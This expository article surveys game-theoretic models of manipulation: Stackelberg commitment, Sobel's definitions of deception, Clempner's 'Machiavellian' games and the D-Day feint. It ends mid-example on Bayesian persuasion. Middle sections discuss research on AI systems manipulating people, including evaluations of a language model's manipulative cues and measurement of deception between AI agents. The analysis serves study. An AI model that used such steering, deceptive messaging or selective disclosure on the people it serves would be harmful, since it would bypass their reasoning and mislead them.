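# Game-theoretic models of manipulation between agents who predict each other's replies

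## Predicting replies, and when that becomes manipulation

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each agent gets also depends on what the others do. Some of its models describe an agent that predicts how others will react and picks the action that will get the reaction it wants. Economists have used these models to study firms that set their output before their rivals do, and computer scientists have used them for police patrols and for software agents that deal with one another. The agent that steers is the manipulator and the agent whose reply it steers is the target, although the mathematics doesn't determine whether this steering should be called manipulation.

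In this literature, a "Machiavellian" agent steers others for its own gain and rules out no method on conventional moral grounds. One model divides the idea into views, tactics and immorality. Psychologists also use the word for a personality trait that they measure with a questionnaire. Neither use depends on what Niccolò Machiavelli believed.

### Games and best replies

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how much that outcome is worth to the player. A strategy either picks one action for certain (a pure strategy) or assigns probabilities to several (a mixed strategy). Players judge a mixed strategy by its expected payoff, which is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. A best reply is any strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what that player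 believes the others will do. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) uses the standard definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's.

In the game below, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The leader's payoff is listed first in each cell. The game is adapted from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), with one point added to the leader's payoff in every cell, which doesn't change either player's best replies.

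| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Up gives the leader one point more than Down whatever the follower does (2 against 1 if the follower goes Left, 4 against 3 if the follower goes Right). A follower who looks at the leader's payoffs will therefore expect Up and choose Left, which gives the follower 1 point instead of 0. The outcome is (2, 1), the game's only Nash equilibrium. Both players would accept (3, 1), the result of Down and Right, in its place, since the leader gains a point and the follower loses nothing. But their willingness isn't enough to reach it, because if the follower went Right, the leader would get 4 by playing Up.

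That argument relied on three assumptions, which Camerer, Ho and Chong set out separately in *Behavioural Game Theory*. Players form beliefs by analysing what others might do (strategic thinking). They choose the best reply to those beliefs. And their beliefs match what the others in fact do (mutual consistency), so nobody is surprised when the strategies are revealed. Camerer and colleagues doubt that mutual consistency holds the first time people play a game, and treat equilibrium as something players may eventually reach through learning.

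Each of these three assumptions can fail. Some people do not think strategically at all and choose more or less at random. Mutual consistency fails in level-k models, where each player reasons through a fixed number of steps and assumes the others reason through fewer. Exact best reply fails in quantal response models, where players choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. Evans and Prokopenko (2021) point out in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* that level-k models keep best reply and quantal response models keep mutual consistency. Their own model can relax both, with a parameter β for how precisely players reply and a parameter γ for how well beliefs match behaviour. Nash equilibrium is the limit in which β grows without bound and γ equals 1.

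Some evidence indicates which assumption fails in practice. Camerer and colleagues fitted a limited-steps model and a quantal response model to 2,558 decisions from three sets of experiments, and the limited-steps model fitted a little better in all three. That model also allowed for noisy replies, so the comparison does not rule out failures of the best-reply assumption. It does suggest that people's beliefs about one another are often wrong, and a liar needs such errors to succeed.

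### What the leader gains by committing

The outcome changes if the leader can commit, which means binding itself to a strategy before the follower moves, in a way the follower can see and believe. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it chooses Right. The leader then gets 3 instead of 2, and the follower still gets 1.

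The leader can do better by committing to randomize, playing Up with probability p. The follower's expected payoff is then p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it is willing to play Right as long as p is at most one half. When the follower plays Right, the leader's expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. This rises with p, so the leader chooses p = 1/2, which gives the leader 3.5 and the follower 0.5. The follower is then indifferent between Left and Right, so this result requires it to break the tie in the leader's favour. This requirement matters little, because a leader that plays Up with probability 0.49 makes Right strictly better for the follower and still gets 3.49.

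The commitment halves the follower's payoff, to an average of 0.5. A follower that ignored the leader and tossed a coin would also average 0.5, whatever the leader did, so the follower no longer gains anything from understanding the game.

In both cases the leader correctly predicts that the follower will choose whichever column gives it the higher payoff, and neither player holds a false belief. The leader's use of this prediction does not lower the follower's payoff in one case but halves it in the other.

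The leader's extra payoff comes from binding itself to a strategy, since it could predict the follower just as well in the simultaneous game and got only 2. The extra payoff also depends on the follower observing that strategy. If the leader tosses its coin and the follower, having seen nothing, expects Up and goes Left, the leader averages 1.5. Korzhyk and colleagues raise this concern about real security forces. At Los Angeles International Airport, a program called ARMOR applied the leader-follower model to police checkpoints and dog patrols, on the assumption that an attacker would study the patrols before choosing a target. Some attackers may not do this, and undercover officers are hard to observe. The follower needs to know only the leader's strategy, not its payoffs.

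The advantage is general. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the same game. The leader can always commit to its strategy from its favourite Nash equilibrium, and if the follower picks a best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that this guarantee needs mixed strategies. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, a player who visibly commits to heads loses every time. Randomising helps only when the follower can learn the odds without seeing the particular draw, as an attacker might after watching an airport for a month.

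All this assumes a competent follower. Suppose instead that the follower picks its better column with probability q and the worse one otherwise. A visible commitment to Down then earns the leader an average of 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, while a visible commitment to Up earns 2q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 2q. The leader therefore does better with Down only if the follower chooses correctly more than three quarters of the time.

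### Lies and deception

So far the leader has acted openly. A false belief is the natural candidate for what turns prediction into manipulation, and *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives separate definitions for several ideas involved. In its basic model, a sender learns the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who forms a belief and makes a decision.

A message is a lie if its accepted meaning is false and the sender knows it, regardless of how the sender expects the receiver to take it. A message is deceptive if some other message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. It is damaging if some other message would have led the receiver to a decision with a higher payoff for the receiver.

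"Closer to the truth" has an exact sense. Write μ(·|m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. In state θ, the message m is deceptive if the sender had another message n, one that leaves some probability on θ, such that

μ(·|m) = p · μ(·|n) + (1 − p) · ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no weight at all. The message m, in other words, produces the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with something wholly false.

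For example, suppose there are two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A ("the state is 0") and B ("the state is 1"). In state 1 the sender always sends B. In state 0 it tosses a coin to choose between A and B. A receiver who knows this strategy and hears B correctly infers that the chance of state 0 is one third, which will match the frequencies over many rounds. But when the state is 0 and the sender sends B, the receiver thinks state 0 has only a one-third chance, whereas A would have made the receiver certain of it. Sobel counts that as deception, so a sender can deceive a receiver who is right on average and knows the sender's strategy. This is possible because the sender has private information. In equilibrium, a sender cannot deceive a receiver who knows everything the sender knows.

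People can lie without deceiving anyone, as when letters of recommendation exaggerate and every reader discounts the praise. They can also mislead with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who talks about real recent crashes to keep another person off a plane. Sobel's definition of deception also covers a sender who tells part of the truth when it could have told all of it.

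Some researchers who measure deception between AI agents define it more narrowly than Sobel does. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) counts false statements of fact as false assertions, which would include an invented approval or test result, but it leaves out omissions and the selective quotation of true facts. Its coding rules would not detect an agent that steered others only by withholding information, although Sobel would call that agent deceptive.

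Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game cannot bind itself and merely announces "Down". Game theorists call this cheap talk, because the message binds nobody and does not itself change the payoffs. A credulous follower believes the announcement and goes Right, the leader plays Up, and the leader gets 4 while the follower gets 0. Sobel's definitions of lying, deception and damage assume that nature draws the state, but they apply directly if we stretch them slightly and treat the leader's own sealed choice as the state. The announcement is then a lie that deceives and damages the follower, and it earns the leader more than any honest commitment could.

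A follower who thinks about the leader's motives avoids this. The leader wants the follower to go Right no matter what the leader plans to play, so it would announce Down in every case, and the announcement carries no information. The follower ignores it and goes Left, and the outcome is (2, 1) again. The leader has still lied, but by Sobel's definition it has not deceived the follower, because the follower's belief no longer depends on the message.

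### Harm, awareness and intent

Sobel's "damage" covers only harm done through a message. It excludes the coin-toss commitment, where the follower believes nothing false and loses because of what the leader does. The airport patrols are a reason to hesitate before calling that loss manipulation. The mathematics is the same, and the police choose their odds to leave an attacker with poor options, but few people would say that the police manipulate the attacker.

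A second problem with using harm as the criterion is that it needs a baseline. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance had it not happened. By that definition, the coin toss harms the follower by half a point if the alternative was the Nash outcome, but it is a gain if the alternative was the 0 that the credulous follower received. Some apparent cases of manipulation also do no clear harm. Carroll and colleagues mention the organ donor form that makes donation the default, which raises registrations because people rarely bother to change a default. One can object that even this harms people by bypassing their deliberation, but that is an objection to how the influence works, regardless of its results.

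Recent work on AI systems has mostly taken that route. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a special case of manipulation. Rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can examine, is not manipulation, and neither is coercion, which forcibly restricts the person's choices. On this definition the credulous follower is manipulated, but the follower who faces the coin toss is not, because it has the right information and reasons from it correctly.

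The definition applies only partly to standard game-theoretic models, which assume that the target chooses a best reply and therefore always reasons correctly. The target can hold false beliefs, either about facts that only the manipulator knows or, if the modeller drops mutual consistency, about what the manipulator will do. But it cannot fall for flattery or the sunk-cost fallacy. To include manipulation that works on a person's judgement, the modeller must relax the best-reply assumption and give some account of which mistakes people make.

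Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Their experiments suggest that more process harm does not reliably lead to more outcome harm. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely participants were to change their beliefs or behaviour. Because the studies counted every change of mind, including those caused by honest arguments, they are weak evidence about how well manipulative cues work. They are better evidence that evaluators cannot measure a model's influence by counting those cues.

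We reach a different conclusion about the coin toss if we define manipulation by the target's awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Carroll and colleagues likewise think that covertness is probably a prerequisite. The follower in a leader-follower game need not know the leader's payoffs. It may see a coin toss and reply sensibly without knowing that the leader chose the odds to produce that reply. The leader might well be manipulating it by these definitions.

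Telling the follower would change nothing, though, because Right would have the same payoff as before and the follower would have no reason to reply differently. The false announcement, by contrast, fails as soon as the follower learns what the leader means to play. A better test for these models seems to be whether the influence survives full disclosure, rather than whether disclosure took place, and the commitment passes that test.

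*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) draws the line elsewhere. It uses "epistemic manipulation" to mean that a player truthfully reveals some of its own future actions, which narrows the continuations the opponent has to consider. In the basic model, an amount of manipulation linear in the game's length is enough to steer play down any theoretically possible path, although the size of the game grows exponentially. By this definition, a leader who reveals that it will play Down is manipulating the follower, even though the follower is no worse off.

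The coin toss is not clearly coercion either. Carroll and colleagues say that a person who is aware of being influenced and does not assent is coerced, not manipulated. They also cite a definition under which coercion leaves the victim only one acceptable option. By that definition, the harmless commitment to Down looks more coercive than the harmful coin toss, because Down makes Right the only sensible choice while the coin toss makes both columns equally good.

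The remaining criterion is intent, which Carroll and colleagues say a system has if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A leader who solves for p and finds one half clearly has intent in this sense. But a program could reach the same value by trial and error, adjusting p against a watchful follower and keeping whatever raised its payoff, without representing the follower at all. The follower would lose just as much. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises this difficulty for accounts that define manipulation as intentional trickery, since most people think that AI systems lack intentions and manipulation might emerge from such systems anyway. But Carroll and colleagues observe that a definition without intent would include a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while exploring.

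They suggest looking for planning from the outside by changing how actions affect the world and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The trial-and-error program would adapt. If the follower's payoff for Up and Left rose from 1 to 2, the follower would go Right only while 1 − p is at least 2p, and the program's p would gradually fall from one half to about one third.

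## Clempner's Machiavellian game: manipulators move first

In 2017 Julio Clempner, of the Instituto Politécnico Nacional in Mexico City, published a leader-follower game in which the leaders are defined as manipulators. The model draws on the psychologists Christie and Geis, who in 1970 described Machiavellian people by their views, tactics and attitude to morality. Clempner represents each of these mathematically.

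"Views" is the belief that the world consists of manipulators and manipulated. Clempner models it as a game with several leaders, the manipulators, and several followers, the targets. The manipulators play a Nash game among themselves, and so do the targets. "Tactics" are the strategies that solve the whole game, a solution Clempner calls the manipulation equilibrium. Clempner models "immorality", a disposition not to become attached to conventional morals, as a learning module that estimates costs and probabilities.

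### States, actions and average costs

Each player moves among a finite set of states and chooses an action in each. Write π(ij|k) for the probability that a player in state i who takes action k goes next to state j. A strategy d(k|i) is the probability of taking action k in state i. Clempner assumes that if a player sticks to a strategy, the share of time it spends in each state i settles down to some value P(i), wherever it began. The central variable of the model is

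c(i,k) = d(k|i) · P(i)

which is the share of time the player spends in state i taking action k. A player who spends 60% of the time in state 1, and takes action A on a quarter of those occasions, has c(1,A) = 0.15. The values of c can't be negative, they must sum to 1, and they must balance for every state j:

Σₖ c(j,k) = Σᵢ,ₖ π(ij|k) · c(i,k)

The left side is the time spent in state j, and the right side is the rate of arrival there. Dividing c(i,k) by the total time spent in state i recovers the strategy.

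A player's average cost, with two manipulators and two targets, is

J = Σ W · c₁(i₁,k₁) · c₂(i₂,k₂) · c₃(i₃,k₃) · c₄(i₄,k₄)

Here W is that player's cost when the four players are in those states and take those actions, averaged over their possible next states. The formula sums these costs, weighting each combination of states and actions by how often it occurs. If the other three players keep their strategies, the total cost is linear in the player's own c, so finding a best reply is a routine calculation.

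Each player's probabilities π depend only on that player's own state and action, so a manipulator can make a target's actions more or less attractive but can't push the target into a different state. Strategies also depend only on a player's own current state, so a manipulator can't reward or punish a target for its last move.

### The equilibrium condition and the solver

The manipulators' strategies are written u and the targets' strategies v. A manipulator's possible gain is its current cost minus the lowest cost it could reach by changing its own strategy while v and the other manipulators' strategies stay fixed. The manipulators are in equilibrium when none of them can gain, and a manipulation equilibrium also requires the targets to meet the same condition with u fixed.

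Clempner computes it iteratively with the extraproximal method. Both conditions go into a single function, along with extra variables that penalise violations. The method minimises this function over the manipulators' strategies and maximises it over the targets' strategies and the penalty variables. Each round has a prediction half-step and a correction half-step. The prediction computes a provisional value for each variable from the current values of the others, penalising large changes. The correction repeats the calculation from the same starting point, but uses the provisional values of the others.

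A toy problem shows why the correction helps. Suppose x is chosen to minimize the product xy and y to maximize it, so the solution is x = y = 0. Start at x = 1, y = 0 with a step size of one half. If both variables move at once, they land at (1, 0.5), which is farther from the solution. With the correction, x is updated using the provisional y of 0.5 and drops to 0.75, so the new point (0.75, 0.5) is closer to the solution than the starting point. Over many steps, the plain method spirals outwards and the corrected one spirals inwards.

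The "prediction" here is part of the algorithm. The algorithm applies it to the targets' variables in the same way as to the manipulators', so it doesn't represent a manipulator who foresees a reply.

### Do the manipulators anticipate anything?

Clempner describes the play in words as follows. The manipulators consider the targets' best reply and choose the strategy that serves them best given that reply, and the targets then observe it and respond. The equilibrium condition doesn't match this description, because it keeps v fixed while a manipulator considers alternatives. A leader gains from moving first only because the follower's reply changes when the leader's strategy does. Taken literally, the condition describes players who all choose at once. In the two-by-two game of the previous section, it leads back to the simultaneous outcome and rules out the profitable commitment to Down.

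The usual definitions avoid this. In *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025), the leader evaluates each possible strategy by the Nash equilibrium the followers would reach in response. For games with several leaders, *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) has each leader choose a strategy together with a conjecture about the followers, and the conjecture must be an equilibrium of the followers' game given all the leaders' strategies. Each leader therefore treats the other leaders' strategies as fixed, but not the followers'. *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (2026) applies the same distinction to robots, which must satisfy leadership conditions towards their followers and Nash conditions towards their peers.

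Clempner has a partial answer. The 2017 model puts both groups' conditions into one problem over u and v, and the targets' condition depends on u, so changing u during the search also changes v. But the problem still includes the manipulators' own condition, which excludes commitments like Down. The objective doesn't correct this, because it sums the gains the manipulators could still make, not their costs, and so equals zero at both good and bad equilibria.

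The later papers come closer to modelling anticipation. *Learning machiavellian strategies for manipulation in Stackelberg security games* (Clempner, 2022) uses the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the standard concept in which followers reply optimally to each leader strategy and break ties in the leader's favour. *Manipulation Game Considering No-Regret Strategies* (Clempner, 2025) also gives a definition that captures anticipation, by evaluating each leader strategy at the followers' best replies to it. But the paper doesn't use this definition in its main problem, which again minimises each level's cost with the other levels' variables fixed.

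### Rival manipulators may have no equilibrium

Keeping the targets fixed has the advantage of guaranteeing a Nash equilibrium. The standard theorem applies because each player's cost function is linear in its own c and the set of permitted values is closed, bounded and convex. The guarantee no longer holds when several leaders actually anticipate their followers.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag work through a small example from Pang and Fukushima. Two leaders choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. A single follower replies with y = 1 − x₁ − x₂, or with 0 if that is negative. Leader 1 minimizes x₁/2 + y, so it prefers a low y, while Leader 2 minimizes −x₂/2 − y, so it prefers a high y.

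When leader 1 raises x₁, it loses half the amount of the increase but lowers y by the full amount, so it always raises x₁ until y reaches zero, at x₁ = 1 − x₂. Leader 2 does best with x₂ = 0 if x₁ is below one half and with x₂ = 1 if it is above. If x₂ starts at 0, leader 1 chooses 1, leader 2 switches to 1, leader 1 drops to 0, leader 2 goes back to 0, and the cycle repeats. At x₁ = 1/2, leader 2 is willing to play 0 or 1, but leader 1 would choose one half only if x₂ were also one half, so no pair of choices is stable.

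The difficulty remains even though Clempner's manipulators can randomise over actions. The targets respond to the manipulators' probabilities, so these probabilities take the place of x₁ and x₂.

The follower in the example always has exactly one best reply, so ties don't cause the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) makes the same point about two-leader games in general. When ties do occur, they add another problem, because each leader must guess which of the tied replies the follower will choose. A leader who expects the worst one may have no optimal strategy, even with continuous costs and a closed and bounded set of choices, as *A method for multi-leader-multi-follower games by smoothing the followers' response function* (2023) explains.

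Equilibria do exist in some classes of these games. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, show that an equilibrium exists if costs are continuous, the set of possible outcomes is closed and bounded, and two further conditions hold. The follower's reply must enter every leader's cost in the same way, and the remaining part of the leaders' costs must have a potential, meaning a single function that changes by exactly as much as a leader's own cost whenever that leader alone moves. In the example above, an equilibrium exists if both manipulators want the same thing from the target, either a low y or a high y.

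*Solving Quadratic Multi-Leader-Follower Games by Smoothing the Follower's Best Response* (2018) proves that equilibria exist for a class of games with quadratic costs. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) adds a stage at which each would-be leader decides whether to lead or follow, and its solutions exist in every finite game. In their 2012 paper, Kulkarni and Shanbhag instead require every leader to respect the other leaders' conjectures about the follower as well as its own. The example then has an equilibrium at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and y = 0, but only because leader 2 may no longer make a move that would prove leader 1's forecast wrong, a restriction that rival manipulators would be unlikely to accept.

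Clempner offers two arguments on this point. The 2017 solver adds a small quadratic penalty that is meant to leave exactly one solution, and Clempner expects the solutions to approach those of the original game as the penalty shrinks. But this uniqueness applies to the penalised problem, and the original game may still have several equilibria. The penalty also favours strategies that spread probability evenly, whether or not these suit the manipulators. The 2025 paper uses the Weierstrass theorem, by which a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum. This gives each player a best strategy against whatever the others are doing, but it doesn't show that there are strategies that are best against one another. Clempner claims convergence to an equilibrium only "if it exists".

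### What the "immorality" module computes

The learning module is an actor-critic system, a reinforcement learning design in which one part chooses actions and another evaluates them. The actor solves the game with the current estimates, draws an action from the resulting strategy and observes the next state. The critic then updates the estimates. It estimates transition probabilities by counting, so if a player took action k in state i 200 times and moved to state j 50 of those times, the estimate of π(ij|k) is about one quarter. For costs, it keeps a running average of the player's costs, with some random noise added. The critic accepts new transition probabilities only if the estimated error falls, and the actor solves the game again.

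Clempner connects this to two moral theories. Deontological morality holds that some acts are right or wrong in themselves, and a Machiavellian player follows it most of the time. Utilitarian morality judges acts by their consequences for everyone, and Clempner uses it to represent immorality. This is an odd choice, because most utilitarians would not call their theory immoral, and because a utilitarian would count the targets' costs in full, whereas the manipulators in the model minimise only their own.

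Nothing in the equations is specifically Machiavellian. The update rules have no term for breaking a rule, telling a lie or hurting a target, and the targets learn by the same rules as the manipulators. An honest shopkeeper who kept track of which discounts brought customers back could use the module unchanged. Clempner's best defence is that the costs could include moral ones. A lie would then have a higher cost for a player with strong principles than for a Machiavellian player, and both would learn these costs from experience. That would be a reasonable model of moral learning, and one could test it by raising the cost of lying and seeing how the equilibrium changed, but the 2017 paper doesn't do this.

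### The numerical example

Clempner tries out the model on two manipulators and two targets, each with four states and two actions. The players first explore, mostly choosing actions that look cheap but sometimes trying others. After ten thousand iterations the estimates begin to stabilise. The players then switch to the strategies from the game solver, and after another thousand iterations the process converges, with an error in the transition estimates of around one in a million. These are the final probabilities that each player takes its first action:

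| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Manipulator 2 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Target 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Target 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

The procedure converges in the example. This is useful evidence about the solver but weak evidence for the learning module, because a running frequency changes less with each new observation whatever the player does. The states and actions have no names, so readers cannot tell what manipulator 1 is doing 80% of the time in state 2. The estimated transition probabilities all lie between 0.19 and 0.31, close to the 0.25 of a random move among four states. The players' choices therefore have little effect on the next state, and the immediate cost matters most.

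Clempner doesn't report the players' average costs at the equilibrium or compare them with their costs when nobody leads. This is a serious omission, because the manipulators may not have gained anything by leading. The previous section's guarantee that leading does at least as well as simultaneous play applies to a single leader and can fail when there are several.

Suppose four firms with no production costs sell the same good, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If all four choose their output at the same time, each earns 5.76. If one firm commits first and the other three reply, the leader earns 9. But if two firms lead and two follow, each leader earns only 5.33, because competition between the leaders raises total output and lowers the price. Neither would give up the lead alone, since it would then earn 2.25 as a follower. Two manipulators can therefore both do worse than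 if neither had tried to lead, but we can't tell from Clempner's figures whether this happened in the example.

There are no human data either. Clempner names tests on real-life scenarios as the obvious next step.

### The later versions

*Learning machiavellian strategies for manipulation in Stackelberg security games* (2022) casts defenders as the manipulators and attackers as the manipulated. Members of each side now cooperate and divide their gains by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The example plans patrols for a smart city. The language of manipulation fits it badly, as it did the airport patrols. This study also involved no human participants.

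*Un juego de manipulación basado en estrategias maquiavélicas* (2022), Clempner's Bayesian-Markov version of the game, gives players private information. Manipulators partly control what the targets know and seek the mechanism that makes the targets most likely to accept a proposal. The paper's example is the manipulation of emotions in a negotiation. The model represents immorality as moral hazard, which economists define as a situation where one party's actions are hidden and someone else bears part of their cost. This improves on the learning module because moral hazard has a definite effect on behaviour. However, moral hazard still depends only on incentives and observation, so it also covers ordinary conduct such as an insured driver parking carelessly.

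In a 2023 version by Clempner and two co-authors, the manipulators by definition get their best Nash equilibrium and the targets get their worst. Players can also give a false impression of their state or their action.

The manipulator's best equilibrium need not be the target's worst, so the two halves of that definition can conflict. Suppose a manipulator and a target must adopt the same technical standard, and both get 3 from standard A and 1 from standard B. Each standard is a Nash equilibrium. A is the best equilibrium for both of them, and B is the target's worst. A manipulator free to choose would pick A, which also benefits the target. If a game has only one equilibrium, it is both the best and the worst, so the manipulator has no choice to make.

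In the 2023 example, two of the four firms move first. These leading firms supposedly build up large positions in futures contracts without driving up the price, and force the other two to keep their prices low. But an action in the model can also stand for a price, a quantity or a location, so the futures market is an interpretation of the computed strategies.

The 2025 version adds a third level. Manipulators move, targets reply, and a second set of manipulators responds to keep the targets compliant. Clempner illustrates this with an oil-industry lobby, national regulators and oil producers. The lobby sponsors reports that exaggerate demand for oil. The regulators respond with subsidies and lighter penalties, and the producers raise output to exploit them.

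Clempner argues that play settles down because the players' costs act as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches equilibrium. The paper calls the resulting strategies "no-regret", a nonstandard use of the term meaning that players won't need to second-guess their moves. It is also a strong assumption that costs fall for every player when the players are rivals. In the example with two leaders and one follower, players who keep switching to their best replies return to where they started, so no Lyapunov function could exist for them.

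The oil story gives the target a false belief, which the 2017 model lacks, but the mathematics doesn't allow for one. The lobby's whole plan is to mislead the regulators about the transition probabilities, yet Clempner assumes that these are common knowledge among all players. Clempner also prints only one set of transition matrices, not a true set and a distorted one. The rows add up to anything from 1.1 to 2.9, although probabilities must add up to 1, and the costs are random. The example therefore provides no evidence about oil lobbying and can't show what the lobby gained by misleading anyone.

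### Is "manipulator" more than a name for the first mover?

Apart from its labels, Clempner's 2017 model is a game with leaders, followers and a procedure for estimating unknown costs. The targets see the manipulators' strategies before they reply, so nobody deceives them about those strategies, and Clempner doesn't report whether they end up worse off. The 2023 paper explains that the two labels indicate the order of play, and it treats every player as a manipulator to some degree. The Bayesian-Markov paper names commitment power as the distinctive feature of a manipulation game, a criterion that would also cover a shop that posts its prices before customers decide what to buy.

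The versions with private information give the strongest support for the label. In the 2025 model, each player privately observes its type and then sends a public message about it, and σ(m|θ) is the probability of reporting m when the true type is θ. A player lies whenever it reports a type other than its own, so one could calculate how often each player lies and how much it gains by lying. That would distinguish a manipulator from a player that merely moves first. But the targets can misreport in the same way, and for the oil market Clempner gives only the rule that turns messages into actions, not any player's reporting strategy.

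## The D-Day feint: lying to an opponent who may see through it

In 1944 the Allies could invade France at Calais or in Normandy. Calais was closer to England, so a landing there would have been easier if the Germans had left it undefended. In an operation called Fortitude South, the Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary, with inflatable tanks, to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated on defending Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

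Clempner's models allow players to misreport what they know, but they include no worked example of a successful lie. The D-Day feint is one such lie, in which the Allies pretended they would attack Calais and then landed in Normandy. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) raises two puzzles about it. The first is why the display influenced the Germans, who knew that their enemy wanted to mislead them and could fake an army cheaply. The second is why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't pretend to attack Normandy and land at Calais, where success was worth more.

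Crawford finds the same pattern in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on Huarong Road and lights fires along it. Cao Cao has read that armies make a show of force where they are weak, so he takes the fires for a bluff, chooses Huarong Road and runs into the ambush. Kongming misled him with a true signal. The win was worth less to Kongming than one on the main road, which both generals would have preferred. These two cases are weak evidence, because people retell such stories when the deception worked, and Crawford admits that the history of D-Day was much more complex.

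The model appeared in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003), and the version here follows Crawford's 2001 slides of the same title. A landing at an undefended Calais is worth a to the Allies, where a is greater than 1, and a landing in an undefended Normandy is worth 1. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. With a = 1.4, the payoffs are as follows, with the Allies' listed first:

| | Defend Normandy | Defend Calais |
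|---|---|---|
| Attack Calais | 1.4, −1.4 | 0, 0 |
| Attack Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Each side has to be unpredictable. If the Germans defend Normandy with probability q, the Allies expect a payoff of 1.4q from attacking Calais and 1 − q from attacking Normandy. The two payoffs are equal when q = 5/12. By the same reasoning, the Allies attack Calais with probability 5/12, and their average payoff is 7/12. They attack the better target less than half the time because the Germans guard it more heavily.

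### Why opponents ignore each other's announcements

Now suppose that the Allies can announce a target before they attack, and that beliefs are mutually consistent, so the Germans know how often each announcement precedes each attack. The Germans can hold the Allies to an average of 7/12 by ignoring the announcement and defending Normandy with probability 5/12. The Allies can guarantee themselves an average of 7/12 by attacking Calais with probability 5/12, however the Germans respond. So the Allies average exactly 7/12 in any equilibrium.

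If the announcement "Calais" carried information, the Germans could use it against the Allies. For instance, if the Allies attacked Calais 60% of the time after announcing it, the Germans would defend Calais, and the Allies would succeed only in the 40% of cases when they attacked Normandy, for an average payoff of 0.4. If the figure were 30%, the Germans would defend Normandy and the Allies would average 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. Any figure other than 5/12 gives the Allies less than 7/12 after that announcement, and they can't make up the loss with another announcement because the Germans can limit them to 7/12 after every one. The chance of an attack on Calais must therefore be 5/12 whatever the Allies announce, so the announcement carries no information. The Germans' reply can't depend on the announcement either, because the Allies are willing to randomise only if the Germans defend Normandy with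 probability 5/12.

Crawford argues more generally that when one side's gain is the other's loss, an informative message would help the receiver and so hurt the sender, who would do better to make it uninformative. Cheap talk can therefore deceive an opponent only if someone is mistaken about how others behave.

In this equilibrium, the Germans defend the wrong place about half the time, and the Allies win at Normandy 34% of the time and at Calais 17%. So the Allies' win at Normandy isn't surprising in itself, even though a win at Calais would have been worth more. The equilibrium doesn't explain why the Allies bothered to build a fake army or why it affected the Germans.

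Crawford considers two ways to explain this without giving up mutual consistency. Hendricks and McAfee modelled Fortitude with costly, noisy signals. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed force between two sites, the defender gets an imperfect report of the division, and some misdirection succeeds in equilibrium. But inflatable tanks cost very little compared with real divisions. The model also treats the two sites as interchangeable, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais in particular. Sobel (1985) studied an enemy who builds a reputation as a friend and later exploits it. This works only if the receiver is unsure whose side the sender is on, and the Germans knew the Allies were their enemies.

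### The prosecutor who must report the result

A sender can gain from a receiver whose beliefs are correct if it can commit in advance to how it will disclose evidence. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while the judge wants correct verdicts and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires a full report of the outcome.

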